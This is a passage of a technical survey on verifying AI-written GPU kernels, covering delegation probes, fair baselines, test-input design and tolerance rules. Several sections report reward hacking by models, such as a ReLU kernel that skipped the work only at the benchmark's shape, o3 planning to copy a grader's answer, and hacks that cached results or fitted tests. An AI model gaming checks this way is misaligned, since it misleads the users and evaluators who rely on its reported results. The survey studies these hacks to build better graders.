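These defences leave open whether the candidate may call a library. If the user only wants faster code, a library call may be the best answer, but an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can write kernels may have to forbid it. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, propose settling this in a contract for each task. The contract defines the valid inputs, the reference, the permitted library routines and the timing rules. A candidate k then has to satisfy three conditions:

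clean(k) = S(k) and I(k) and M(k)

S(k) means the outputs of candidate k match the reference's on valid inputs, within a justified tolerance. I(k) means k does the core work itself when the task requires a custom kernel. M(k) means the reported time covers all the work that produced the output.

The same library call can be acceptable in one task and a violation in another. Calling PyTorch's addition defeats the purpose if the task is to write a kernel that adds two arrays, but the contract may allow it if the task is to write a matrix multiplication and then add a small correction. The grader therefore needs to know both whether a candidate calls a routine and whether the output depends on it.

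KernelAudit tests this by interfering with the call. It first records which PyTorch operations the candidate uses and picks out those that do a substantial share of the work. Then it runs the candidate again with the same input and random seed, but replaces the results of the suspected operations with random noise of a similar size and spread. If y is an entry of the original output and y′ the same entry after the replacement, it computes

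Δ = max |y − y′| / max(|y|, 10⁻¹²)

where the outer maximum is over all entries. If Δ exceeds 0.001 and the contract forbids the operation, the candidate fails.

Suppose the correct output has the rows (2, 8) and (15, 18), and the task requires a custom kernel. One candidate calls PyTorch to compute the answer and uses its own kernel only to copy it. When the probe replaces PyTorch's answer with the rows (7, 1) and (4, 12), the candidate returns those numbers, which shows that PyTorch computed the answer. Another candidate makes the same call but discards the result and computes the answer with its own kernel. The replacement doesn't change its output, so the probe detects no delegation.

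The probe cannot detect a candidate that bypasses PyTorch and calls NVIDIA's libraries directly. So KernelAudit also records the kernels that run on the GPU and compares their names with 23,666 kernel names from those libraries.

Li, Song and colleagues examined 716 candidates, including 60 that they had built to delegate their work. They found 313 violations of the implementation condition and 118 of the output condition. The noise probe alone accounted for 299 of the 313. KernelAudit's implementation checks missed eight of the 60 candidates built to delegate. They found no timing violations, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because KernelAudit also missed the one test program that hid its work on another stream.

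Many of the 313 weren't cheating by the rules their developers had set. The original prompts for the two largest collections did not forbid library calls in general, but the researchers applied a stricter contract. The researchers also rejected a handwritten kernel that spent 99.6% of its GPU time in NVIDIA's routines. Two human reviewers accepted the same program because its description said that it left the matrix multiplications unchanged. An evaluator can avoid such disputes by stating the rule before the agent starts.

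### A fair baseline

A speedup can mislead even when the candidate is correct and the timing is accurate, because it also depends on how fast the reference runs. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have units called Tensor Cores that multiply matrices much faster than the ordinary ones. PyTorch can use them for standard 32-bit numbers in a mode called TF32, which loses some precision. KernelBench's reference ran without TF32, so a candidate could look much faster just by turning it on.

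Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, turned TF32 on for the reference as well. They added hidden tests that multiply the usual inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. These tests were meant to catch programs such as GPT-5.5's kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard inputs were never negative, so the kernel returned them unchanged, and the reported speedup was 374-fold.

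GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models tested, with five attempts per problem. Its average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 under the standard rules to 0.88 under the new ones, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from turning on TF32 in the baseline. On sequences of operations, which often include matrix multiplications, this cut the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests alone reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and TF32 then reduced it to 0.90.

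GPT-5.5 may still be able to write fast kernels. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch already uses Tensor Cores, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on the sequences of operations. But they ran PyTorch without its optimizing compiler, and using the compiler would have made PyTorch a harder baseline for many tasks.

### What comparing outputs cannot judge

A negative input shows that the ReLU kernel is wrong, but not whether the model meant to exploit the test or made a careless assumption. Sometimes there is other evidence of intent. After o3 had planned to copy a grader's answer, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. In a less clear case, some agents wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that the label was debatable.

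Whether a model meant to cheat matters less when checking a single candidate than when measuring how often the model cheats, or when judging code that passes every test using a method the task was meant to exclude. Evaluators have tried using hidden tests and having a language model read the code.

Shetty and Jain (2025) use a language model to detect reward hacks in GSO, a benchmark in which agents speed up real software projects. Their HackDetector gives GPT-5 the tests, a human expert's solution, the agent's solution and a set of criteria. It runs this check several times and takes the majority verdict. On average, it classified 30% of attempts as reward hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts on average and as many as 30% for o3. Some hacks stored earlier results, while others removed features or fitted the code to the tests. Many still failed the benchmark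 because GSO requires 95% of the expert's speedup. The hack rates depend on GPT-5's judgment, but Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the flagged cases by hand. This helps with false alarms but provides little evidence of how many hacks the detector missed.

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared hidden tests with a language model's review on 154 difficult programming problems. They hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and found that this added very little to the review. On the 145 problems with clear instructions, six of Claude Code's solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two of those six were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other solutions passed every test by using a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. The language model did well in clear cases, but people mostly reviewed solutions that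 one of the methods had flagged, so the study can't reliably estimate the model's miss rate.

Hidden tests are probably more useful for numerical code, because a grader with a reference can produce as many new inputs as it needs, including unusual ones. Gabor and colleagues had a fixed list of tests for each problem. In *KernelBench-Verified*, the hidden inputs affected the results on 14% of the problems. Two language models then reviewed the 453 kernels that had passed and still beat PyTorch. Only six were flagged by both, and Zhang and colleagues judged two of those to be legitimate.

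It therefore makes sense to run the tests first and save review for the fast candidates that pass, because wrongly accepting one of those would do the most damage. Review can also improve the automatic checks. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* describes a system for live kernel-writing contests in which a language model looks for exploits, and its most confident findings become fixed rules that take little compute to run. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a kernel-writing model of the same name and applied strict rules of this kind before scoring each program.

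METR warns that penalizing a model during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find the weakness in the grader and then fixing the grader.

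## Choosing the test inputs

Isolation ensures that a candidate computes its outputs itself. A grader can check whether they are correct only for the inputs it runs, and most graders choose those inputs at random.

### What passing random tests establishes

Setting the chance of passing n independent tests, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for the failure rate p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of a candidate that has passed n tests. The bound is 45% after 5 tests, 9% after 32 and 0.3% after 1,000. KernelBench's five tests therefore can't rule out a candidate that fails on four inputs in ten.

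With many attempts per task, some faulty candidates will pass all the tests. Of 300 candidates that each fail on 45% of inputs, about 15 will pass five tests.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the inputs came from. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, point out that KernelBench's usual inputs lie between 0 and 1. On such inputs a candidate can leave out a ReLU unnoticed, as GPT-5.5's did, or the step in softmax that subtracts the largest value before taking exponentials. That step prevents overflow, which never happens with exponentials of numbers below 1. Drawing more inputs from the same range would not reveal either omission.

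### Different values find more than extra draws

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelMutate*, measured this on 838 AI-written CUDA programs from three public collections, all solutions to KernelBench tasks. They kept each task's array shapes fixed and changed the values in the arrays. Their full suite combined 21 patterns of values with a few other tests, including some in two 16-bit number formats. The last column of the table gives the number of programs that failed in single precision, the format the tasks normally use.

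| Inputs | Candidates flagged | Flagged in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random draws | 177 | 177 |
| 32 random draws | 179 | 179 |
| Eight value distributions, 4 seeds each | 289 | 289 |
| Boundary values (zeros, extreme sizes), 32 tests | 309 | 309 |
| Full suite, up to 32 runs | 692 | 313 |

Increasing the number of random draws from 5 to 32 lowers the bound on the failure rate from 45% to 9%, but it revealed only two more failing candidates. Apparently, almost every candidate in these collections failed on either most of the usual random inputs or hardly any of them. Running the same number of tests with different input values revealed more than a hundred additional failing candidates.

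The jump to 692 overstates the benefit of the broader tests. Of the 548 candidates that had passed on five random draws, 362 failed the broader tests only in the 16-bit formats. All but three of those 362 failed to run on 16-bit inputs that the reference could handle, but nobody had promised that they would support those formats. In single precision, the full suite flagged only four more candidates than the boundary values did.

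More worryingly, 136 of the 548 accepted candidates, about a quarter, failed in single precision once the values changed. Even these failures aren't all bugs, because Li and colleagues assumed that every finite number was a valid input, which the original tasks don't specify. One candidate added 10⁻¹² before dividing by an array's norm, while the reference did not, so the two produced infinities in different places when the inputs were extremely small. Whether this difference matters depends on what the user needs.

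Another candidate computed ReLU correctly but wrote the result over its input. If the input contains negative numbers, this corrupts the array for any later operation that reads it; otherwise the array stays the same. A grader that compares only the returned arrays would miss the bug on any input, so it should also check that the candidate leaves its inputs unchanged.

### Why array shape matters

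Some bugs appear only at certain input shapes. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) wrote kernels containing mistakes that language models are known to make. One computes softmax in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels. It processes each row in a block whose length is a power of two and fills any leftover places with a dummy value.

The faulty kernel fills leftover places in a block with 0, whose exponential is 1, instead of minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. The row (1, 2, 3) needs a block of four, so one place is left over. The exponentials of the three numbers are about 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which sum to 30.19. The faulty kernel adds 1 for the leftover place and divides by 31.19, so it returns (0.087, 0.237, 0.644) instead of (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). A row of 256 numbers fills its block exactly, so the bug doesn't affect the result.

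The input values matter too, because if the row contained a 10, whose exponential is about 22,000, the extra 1 in the sum would change the result by less than 0.01%. The kernel failed 13 of 30 tests that mixed awkward and ordinary widths.

In a companion study, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, Sarkar (2026) compared seven ways of choosing inputs on 10 faulty kernels and 16 correct ones, with eight runs per kernel. Five of them show the pattern:

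| Inputs | Failed runs, faulty kernels | Failed runs, correct kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary widths (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixture of widths | 71% | 0% |
| Boundary widths (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| 5% of values replaced by zero, infinity or NaN | 94% | 73% |
| Adversarial values | 99% | 94% |

Two softmax kernels had this kind of bug. Tests at the ordinary widths, which are all powers of two, never caught either one. Tests at boundary widths caught one in every run and the other in 62% of runs.

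The adversarial inputs mixed zeros, tiny numbers, huge numbers, infinities and NaN, the value that stands for an undefined result such as 0/0. They exposed nearly all the bugs, but 94% of the runs on correct kernels also failed. Sarkar traced these false alarms to a rule that treated any NaN in the output as an error, even where the reference also returned NaN. A better rule requires NaNs and infinities to appear in the same positions in both outputs.

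This collection of bugs is small, and the bugs may be too easy to catch for a reliable ranking of the methods. When Li and colleagues adapted eleven testing strategies to the collection, every strategy caught all ten bugs at least once, even a strategy that used only five random draws.

### Which shapes and values are fair

If a task promises a single input shape, rejecting a candidate for wrong results at another shape is a false reject. Zhang and colleagues kept shapes fixed in *KernelBench-Verified* for this reason. They describe a kernel by GPT-5.5 whose loop runs over exactly 64 channels. Because this number is fixed, the compiler can unroll the loop and keep intermediate results in registers, which helped make the kernel 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel would give wrong answers with more than 64 channels, but the task never has more.

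A task can instead cover a whole class of input shapes. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes that the task's specification define this class and that the grader test random shapes from it that the agent hasn't seen.

Tests need to vary the values at the shape the grader times, even if they also cover other shapes. GPT-5.5's false ReLU kernel returned its input unchanged only when the input was exactly 4,096 by 393,216, the benchmark's shape. At any other shape it ran a proper ReLU, so testing negative numbers there would not have exposed the fault.

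Some input values can also make a test flag correct code. Single precision can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Adding 3 × 10³⁸ twice and then subtracting it once overflows to infinity, but adding, subtracting and adding again gives 3 × 10³⁸. Both orders are legitimate ways to compute the sum. When Li and colleagues tested Sarkar's kernels, boundary values raised alarms on 7 of the 16 correct ones. The full suite also flagged seven, because of single-precision inputs near overflow.

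Much smaller numbers can cause the same problem when positive and negative terms nearly cancel, because the rounding errors may then be large compared with the result. Du and colleagues found that a correct kernel summing 4,096 terms failed KernelBench's tolerance when they multiplied inputs of mixed sign by 300. Much larger inputs of a single sign did not cause failures, because the tolerance grew with the output. A fuzzer they rebuilt from its published description rejected correct kernels 107 times.

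A grader needs to check its inputs before using them to judge candidate programs. It can first run each input through the reference implementation and drop those that cause an error or an unexpected NaN or infinity. Zhang and colleagues dropped 2 of their 1,000 combinations of task and input this way. The grader should then run the remaining inputs through a second correct implementation that adds numbers in a different order. If the two implementations' outputs differ by more than the tolerance, that input can't show that a candidate is wrong.

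### A missing half-sum

Tests with ordinary input shapes miss some bugs because a later operation hides them. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes an AI-written kernel that passed KernelBench's test even though it left out half of a sum.

The task is to apply a convolution that produces 16 channels, take the smallest of the 16 values at each position, sum the 64 minima in each column, apply the GELU function and add a bias. GELU(x) is x multiplied by the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. It is almost equal to x for large positive x and almost zero for x below about −3.

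The agent combined the minimum and the sum in one kernel. Each block of 256 threads stores partial sums in shared memory. A loop should then repeatedly add the upper half of them to the lower half, going from 256 to 128, 64 and 32, so that a single warp can add the rest. Because of a wrong loop bound, the loop stops at 64. The warp reads only the first 32 partial sums, so rows 32 to 63 of the column are left out of the total.

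With KernelBench's random inputs, the convolution's outputs are roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.13. The smallest of 16 such outputs usually lies between −0.4 and −0.1. Adding 32 of these minimums gives a number between −10 and −4, and adding all 64 gives about twice as much. The kernel might compute −7 instead of −14, a large error, but GELU then turns both numbers into almost exactly zero. Biberstein and colleagues simulated 400,000 output positions. The sum of 32 minimums never rose above −3.7, and the two programs' final outputs never differed by more than 0.0005, far below the tolerance of 0.01.

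To find inputs that expose the bug, suppose all 64 minima in a column equal m. The candidate then computes GELU(32m) and the reference computes GELU(64m). Both add the same bias at the end, so we can ignore it.

| m | Candidate, GELU(32m) | Reference, GELU(64m) | Bug visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.000 | 0.000 | No |
| −0.10 | −0.002 | 0.000 | No |
| −0.05 | −0.088 | −0.002 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
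| 0.10 | 3.198 | 6.400 | Yes |

For negative sums, the difference exceeds 0.01 only when the half-sum is above about −2.7, so m has to be above about −0.084. But m also can't be too close to zero, because the sum and half-sum would then be nearly equal.

The scalings in *KernelBench-Verified* differ in whether they move the sums out of the flat part of GELU. Multiplying the input by 3 pushes the sums further into it. Multiplying by −1 probably doesn't help, because the smallest of 16 numbers centered on zero is still usually negative. Multiplying by 0.01 turns a half-sum of −7 into −0.07 and a full sum of −14 into −0.14. GELU maps these to −0.033 and −0.062, and the difference of 0.029 is nearly three times the tolerance. This assumes that the convolution's own bias is negligible, since scaling the input doesn't scale that bias.

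A test is more reliable if it sets the parameters as well as the input. If the input is all zeros and the convolution's bias is 0.1 in every channel, each convolution output is exactly 0.1. Before the final bias, the reference gives 6.4 and the candidate gives about 3.2.

The same reasoning works for other tasks. The tester looks for operations that discard information, such as a ReLU, a clamp or a minimum, and works backward to find inputs for which those operations discard less. Biberstein and colleagues built a tool, DIRIGO, that automates the search by treating the inputs as unknowns and solving for values that produce a disagreement.

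### Averages, cancellation and exact values

Averaging can also hide errors. One KernelBench task takes a large square matrix of predictions p and a list of targets t, each of which is 1 or −1, and averages max(0, 1 − p × t) over all entries. Each target belongs to a column, but a kernel written by the model Kimi K2.6 applied each target to a row. With independent random numbers in a matrix of 32,768 rows and columns, the two versions give nearly the same average. The kernel passed all four scalings that Zhang and colleagues used.

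An input with a pattern reveals the mistake. For example, if both rows of a small matrix are (1, 0) and the targets are (1, −1), the correct terms are 0 and 1 in each row, and their average is 0.5. The faulty kernel computes 0 and 1 in the first row but 2 and 1 in the second, so its average is 1. For a similar reason, METR randomized the variance of the inputs to repair some tasks whose outputs barely depended on the random seed.

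Tests of normalization kernels need inputs that are large but close together. One of GPT-5.5's kernels computed the variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula is algebraically correct, but rounding can remove every useful digit. For the numbers 10,000 and 10,002, the variance is 1. In single precision, the average of the squares and the square of the average both round to 100,020,000, so the formula returns 0. Zhang and colleagues measured an error below 0.0001 on the standard inputs and 0.236 when they multiplied the inputs by 3.

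Other bugs appear only at one exact input value. In *RACER*, Vu and Tan (2026) studied 82 bugs in published GPU libraries and found seven that depended on values that random tests rarely or never produce. One was in hardshrink, a function that replaces numbers close to zero with zero. At the default threshold of 0.5, the kernel gave the right result for every number on either side of the threshold, but for an input of exactly 0.5 it returned 0.5 instead of 0.

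Another 11 of the bugs depended on conditions that the tests did not vary, including memory contents, array layouts and parameter settings. One library's log-softmax, for example, always normalized along the last axis, even when the caller specified a different one.

### A practical schedule

These cases suggest a set of inputs that a grader can adapt to each task, leaving out whatever the task doesn't promise to support.

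| What to vary | Inputs to include | Typical bug exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Values at the timed shape | Fresh random numbers, negative numbers, small and large scales, zeros, a constant array | Missing ReLU, error hidden by a flat function |
| Structure of the values | Ties, exact thresholds, rows and columns with different averages, large numbers close together | Wrong tie-breaking, swapped axes, unstable variance |
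| Shape | Sizes 1, 3 and 7, sizes just above and below a power of two, random unseen sizes | Wrong filler, skipped final block |
| Number format | Every promised format, with values suited to its range | Overflow, refusal to run |
| Layout | Transposed arrays, and slices that skip elements | Reading memory in the wrong order |
| Parameters | Different axes, thresholds and other settings | A setting that the kernel ignores |

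The first test inputs should be fresh random numbers. In single precision, five ordinary random draws flagged 177 of the 313 candidates that Li and colleagues' full test suite flagged, so this quick step can remove many bad candidates early. Random numbers also expose bugs that more regular inputs miss. Du and colleagues put more than 10,000 deliberate faults into correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems, and 90 of the faults showed up only on arrays full of random numbers. In an array that is mostly zeros, a kernel that reads the wrong element will usually get another zero.

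After that, a few well-chosen inputs can catch more faults than a larger set of arbitrary ones. In the same study, KernelBench's five random inputs caught 83.1% of the faults known to be detectable, while one random input and one chosen for the task together caught 98.0%. The researchers used the faults themselves to choose the task-specific inputs, which inflates the result, but the figure was still 94.8% on faults they had held back from that selection.

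The test inputs should include large finite values even if the task excludes infinity and NaN. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a normalization kernel that KernelBench's check accepted but that returned NaN for an input of one million. Whether to include infinity and NaN depends on the task. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for running products that stops once the product reaches zero and leaves zeros in the remaining places. Zhang and colleagues counted this as a hack, but it is right for every finite input. Its output is wrong only if an infinity or NaN comes later in the row, because multiplying either by zero gives NaN.

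The 16-bit formats need their own test values. The largest finite number in FP16 is 65,504, so squaring 300 overflows. BF16 has almost the same range as single precision but keeps only two or three significant digits. Test values written for single precision may therefore become infinite in FP16, and numbers meant to be close together may become identical in BF16.

Layout is easy to overlook because PyTorch can transpose a matrix without moving any data. If memory holds 1, 2, 3, 4 as the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the transposed matrix has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 4), but memory still holds 1, 2, 3, 4. A kernel that reads memory in order will process the original matrix instead of the transposed one. Test software can accidentally hide this bug. Sarkar's fuzzer generated arrays with unusual layouts, but the program that passed them to the kernels first converted them to the ordinary layout.

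The schedule shouldn't be completely fixed, since an agent could learn to expect it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their four scalings. A grader can keep the categories but vary the details each time, for instance by choosing a random scale factor between 0.001 and 0.1 instead of always using 0.01.

Storing seeds is essential when details of the test inputs are random. Sarkar's system derives the seed for each test from one master seed. It picks random array sizes that fit a short description of the operation, in which arrays can share a dimension. For a matrix multiplication, the first array is M by K and the second is K by N, so any choice of M, K and N gives a valid test. The system also saves the complete input of every failed test, so the test can be replayed even if a later version of the software generates different numbers from the same seed. It then looks for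 the smallest array shape that still fails, which was 1 by 1 by 3 for the Triton softmax kernel.

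## Deciding how close two outputs must be

Even with good test inputs, a grader needs a rule for how far a candidate's output may differ from the reference's. The usual rule, which PyTorch applies to every entry of the output, is

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol·|y|

where x is the candidate's value, y is the reference's, atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol is the relative tolerance. The relative part grows with the size of the answer. The absolute part leaves some room when y is close to zero and the relative part shrinks to almost nothing.

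People mostly choose tolerances by hand. KernelBench has since tightened its original 0.01 to 10⁻⁴ in single precision, but not in the 16-bit formats. The six graders that Li and colleagues examined for KernelAudit had single-precision tolerances ranging from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². When a test keeps failing on correct code, the easy fix is to loosen its tolerance. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that developers had loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they had tightened them. One library's test had an absolute tolerance of 10,000.

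### How a fixed tolerance fails

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found that KernelBench's tolerance accepts wrong kernels and rejects correct ones. One task applies softmax to each row of a matrix with N = 393,216 columns, filled with random numbers between 0 and 1. Softmax turns entry xᵢ of a row into

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(x_N))

Every x is at least 0 and less than 1, so every exponential is at least 1 and less than e ≈ 2.718. The numerator is therefore less than e, and the denominator, a sum of N such terms, is at least N. This gives

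yᵢ < e/N = 2.718 / 393,216 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶

A candidate that returns only zeros is wrong by yᵢ, but the absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is more than 14 times the largest possible output, so the candidate passes on every possible random draw. Martínez and Sorensen also got KernelBench to accept a kernel that skipped half of the outputs and one that stored every value one place too far right.

New inputs help only if they make some outputs large. Martínez and Sorensen suggest drawing the inputs from between 0 and 10, but with rows this long, the largest output would still be about 10/N, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The four scalings that Zhang and colleagues use keep every output below 10⁻⁵. Putting a single 20 in each row would work, because exp(20) is about 485 million and the other exponentials add up to only about 676,000. The correct output there is 0.999, so a program that returns zero fails.

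KernelBench also rejected a textbook kernel that multiplies a matrix by a vector. Each output is the sum of about a million (2²⁰) products, which the kernel adds from left to right. The largest difference from PyTorch's result was 53.5. Martínez and Sorensen then switched to Kahan summation, which calculates how much each addition lost to rounding and corrects for it in the next one. The largest difference fell to about 0.03, and the kernel passed.

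The outputs are probably much larger than they say, because if the outputs were of order one, a difference of 0.03 would fail too. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, as KernelBench's usually are, the average product is 1/4 and a sum of 2²⁰ products is about 262,000. The rule then allows a difference of about 26, which is consistent with both verdicts. The textbook kernel's largest error would be only about 0.02% of the answer.

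Five AI-written matrix multiplication kernels passed at a tolerance of 10⁻³ but failed at 10⁻⁴ because of a default setting in Triton. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, Triton's multiplication routine uses TF32 for single-precision inputs, which cuts the fraction part of each number from 23 bits to 10 before multiplying. When Martínez and Sorensen set Triton to use full single precision and changed nothing else, all five passed at 10⁻⁴, although this setting is considerably slower. The task's designer should say whether TF32 is acceptable, because otherwise the choice of tolerance will determine this unintentionally.

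Zhang and colleagues chose a tolerance of 10⁻³ for *KernelBench-Verified* because they estimated that legitimate rounding errors could reach 6 × 10⁻⁴ in a chain of operations. When they tried 10⁻⁴ instead, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25 because the stricter tolerance mostly removed tasks with long sums, on which its kernels were slow. Under the looser tolerance, eight of the fast kernels that passed used incorrect algebra for transposed convolution, with errors too small for the test to catch.

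The right tolerance depends on the input, so choosing a better fixed value won't solve the problem. Shi simulated correct versions of one 16-bit normalization kernel and found that they needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs, but 0.125 on rows whose values were nearly all zero. *MKEvolve* (2026) reports the same difficulty with chains of 16-bit operations, where every fixed threshold either rejected correct outputs or missed bugs. It builds kernels from smaller modules and checks each one separately, before a later operation can hide an error.

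### A more accurate reference

Sometimes the reference is the less accurate program. Shi gives an example from Liger-Kernel, an open-source library of kernels for training language models. For one entry of a BF16 gradient, the library's kernel returned 0.00146484 and PyTorch returned 0.0018158. A calculation in double precision, which carries about 16 digits, gave 0.00146491. PyTorch's value was 24% too high, but its default tolerances would reject the kernel, which was almost exactly right. In Shi's tests, those defaults rejected 24% of runs of correct Liger kernels.

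A grader can avoid this by computing the reference in double precision. Sarkar did this in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, then rounded the result to the candidate's format and allowed a fixed absolute error for each combination of operation and format. This method caught all nine faulty kernels in the first version of the collection and passed all 15 correct ones.

Even with a more accurate reference, the grader must still decide how much error to allow a candidate that works in lower precision. The reference may also be the wrong standard if the task is to reproduce another library's results. Liger-Kernel's developers once made a kernel less accurate so that it would round an intermediate value as another library does. Both versions passed Shi's accuracy check, so the check would have missed the difference in such a task.

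### Tolerances measured from correct runs

One way to set the tolerance is to measure the errors of a kernel known to be correct. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, recorded the largest absolute error in each run of a correct kernel and set the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. Each combination of operation and number format got its own tolerance, and most were far smaller than the hand-picked ones. For 16-bit attention, the tolerance fell from 0.05 to 0.0000229, a factor of 2,184.

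The new tolerances raised the detection rate on faulty kernels from 73.2% to 82.4% of 2,467 runs, but false alarms on correct kernels rose from 0 to 20 of 1,882 runs. The largest gains came from softmax kernels that fill leftover places with the wrong value, a bug that often has a small effect. For one of them, detection in 16-bit precision rose from 28% to 66%. A kernel that left out a factor of one half was wrong nearly everywhere, so the old tolerance already caught it in 96% of runs and the new one did no better.

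A false alarm rate of 1.1% per run can reject many correct candidates, because a candidate usually has to pass every test. If the alarms were independent, a correct candidate would fail at least one of 32 tests about 29% of the time. The alarms actually clustered in a few combinations of operation and format, so most correct candidates would fail less often than this and a few would fail much more often. Sarkar counted false alarms on the same runs that had set the tolerances, so the rate on new runs is probably higher. When Shi applied the same formula to kernels from three libraries, with PyTorch as the reference, it rejected 31% to 41% of later correct runs.

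A suitable absolute tolerance also depends on the size of the outputs. Sarkar's tolerance for 16-bit softmax is 2.29 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than three times the largest possible output in KernelBench's softmax task. The tolerance would have to be measured again for rows as long as the ones in that task.

KernelAudit instead measures a new tolerance for every test input. It runs the reference in single precision and in double precision and computes d, the absolute difference between the two results, for each entry of the output. Then it sets

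atol = max(10⁻⁸, 4 × the 99th percentile of d)

rtol = max(10⁻⁵, 4 × the 99th percentile of d/|r|)

where r is the double-precision result. The grader compares the candidate with the single-precision reference using these two values. In the softmax task, atol would be 10⁻⁸, so a program that returns zeros would fail. The absolute part still protects correct kernels near zero. A tanh kernel passed even though one of its outputs had a relative error of 34%, because no output was off by more than 2 × 10⁻⁷.

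KernelAudit abstains if the formula gives a relative tolerance above 10⁻³, since a tolerance that wide might let a wrong candidate through. It also abstains if the reference returns NaN or infinity or can't run in the required precision. In the audit by Li and colleagues, the 10⁻³ ceiling was the most common reason for unresolved checks, accounting for 132 of 445. A grader that has to reach a verdict can try a different input instead of abstaining.

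The method assumes that a correct candidate is about as accurate as the reference. In the matrix-vector task, PyTorch's error is tiny, so KernelAudit's formula would allow a difference of about 3 and reject the textbook kernel, as KernelBench did. Rejecting it is reasonable if the user wants PyTorch's accuracy, but not if the user would accept any ordinary order of addition.

### A bound that grows with √n

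The remaining approach is to calculate how much rounding error a correct program could make. Let u be the largest relative error from rounding a number once, which is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, in single precision. If a program adds n terms and every rounding error is as large as possible and points the same way, the total error is about n·u times the sum of the terms' absolute values. In practice, many of the errors cancel. If they behave like independent random numbers that average zero, the total grows only with √n, as the distance covered in a random walk does. For terms t₁ to tₙ, the bound that Shi uses is approximately

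|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ λ·√n·u·(|t₁| + … + |tₙ|)

and under this model it holds with probability at least 1 − 2n·exp(−λ²/2).

For the matrix-vector product, n is 2²⁰, so √n is 1,024 and √n·u is about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. The terms are all positive and add up to about 262,000, which makes the bound 16λ. To keep the chance of a false alarm on one output below one in a million, λ has to be about 7.5, which makes the bound 120. The textbook kernel's difference of 53.5 is well within that. The worst-case bound would be more than 16,000, so a kernel that left out 6% of the products would pass.

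A kernel that left out 400 of the million products would pass even the smaller bound, because those 400 add up to only about 100. Catching that bug requires a different input, such as one in which most of the products are zero.

The model's assumption that errors average zero is not quite true here. Once the running total passes 131,072, neighboring single-precision numbers are 1/64 apart, so adding a product smaller than 1/128 changes nothing. With uniform inputs, about 5% of the products are that small. Rounding increases some of the larger products, but not enough to offset the loss, so the final total is about 40 too low. This bias explains most of the 53.5. It also grows faster than √n, so for much longer sums the bound could reject a correct kernel. Shi points out a similar problem with arrays of identical values, whose rounding errors repeat, and offers a mode that uses worst-case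 bounds instead.

The bound depends on the sizes of the terms, so it stays wide when positive and negative terms cancel. In the sum 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1, the absolute values total about 200 million, and a single rounding error can be as large as several units, so both 0 and 1 are acceptable answers. The usual rule would allow only a tiny difference because the exact answer is 1.

The table applies four rules to typical outputs of the two tasks, assuming uniform inputs.

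| Rule | Allowed difference, softmax | Softmax kernel that returns zeros | Allowed difference, matrix-vector | Textbook matrix-vector kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| atol = rtol = 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | Accepted | 26 | Rejected |
| atol = rtol = 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | Accepted | 262 | Accepted |
| KernelAudit's formula | 10⁻⁸ | Rejected | About 3 | Rejected |
| √n bound with λ = 7.5 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Rejected | 120 | Accepted |

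Real kernels combine sums with other operations, and errors carry over from one operation to the next. Shi's tool, numoracle, tracks these errors automatically. The tester writes a reference (10 to 29 lines for the Liger kernels) that states the number format of each intermediate result, and the tool calculates a separate bound for every entry of the output.

On each of two GPUs, numoracle raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels and harmless variants of them. It caught 116 of 124 deliberate faults, while four fixed rules caught between 59 and 83. Shi also tried 400 ways of tuning a fixed tolerance for the Liger kernels. Those that kept false alarms to 1% on every group of inputs caught at most 31 of 53 faults, while numoracle caught 50. These results provide little evidence about the √n part of the method, because the final rounding to the output format dominated most of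 the bounds. Checking the outputs typically took about 83 times as long as running the kernel, but only 5 to 14 milliseconds on the faster GPU.

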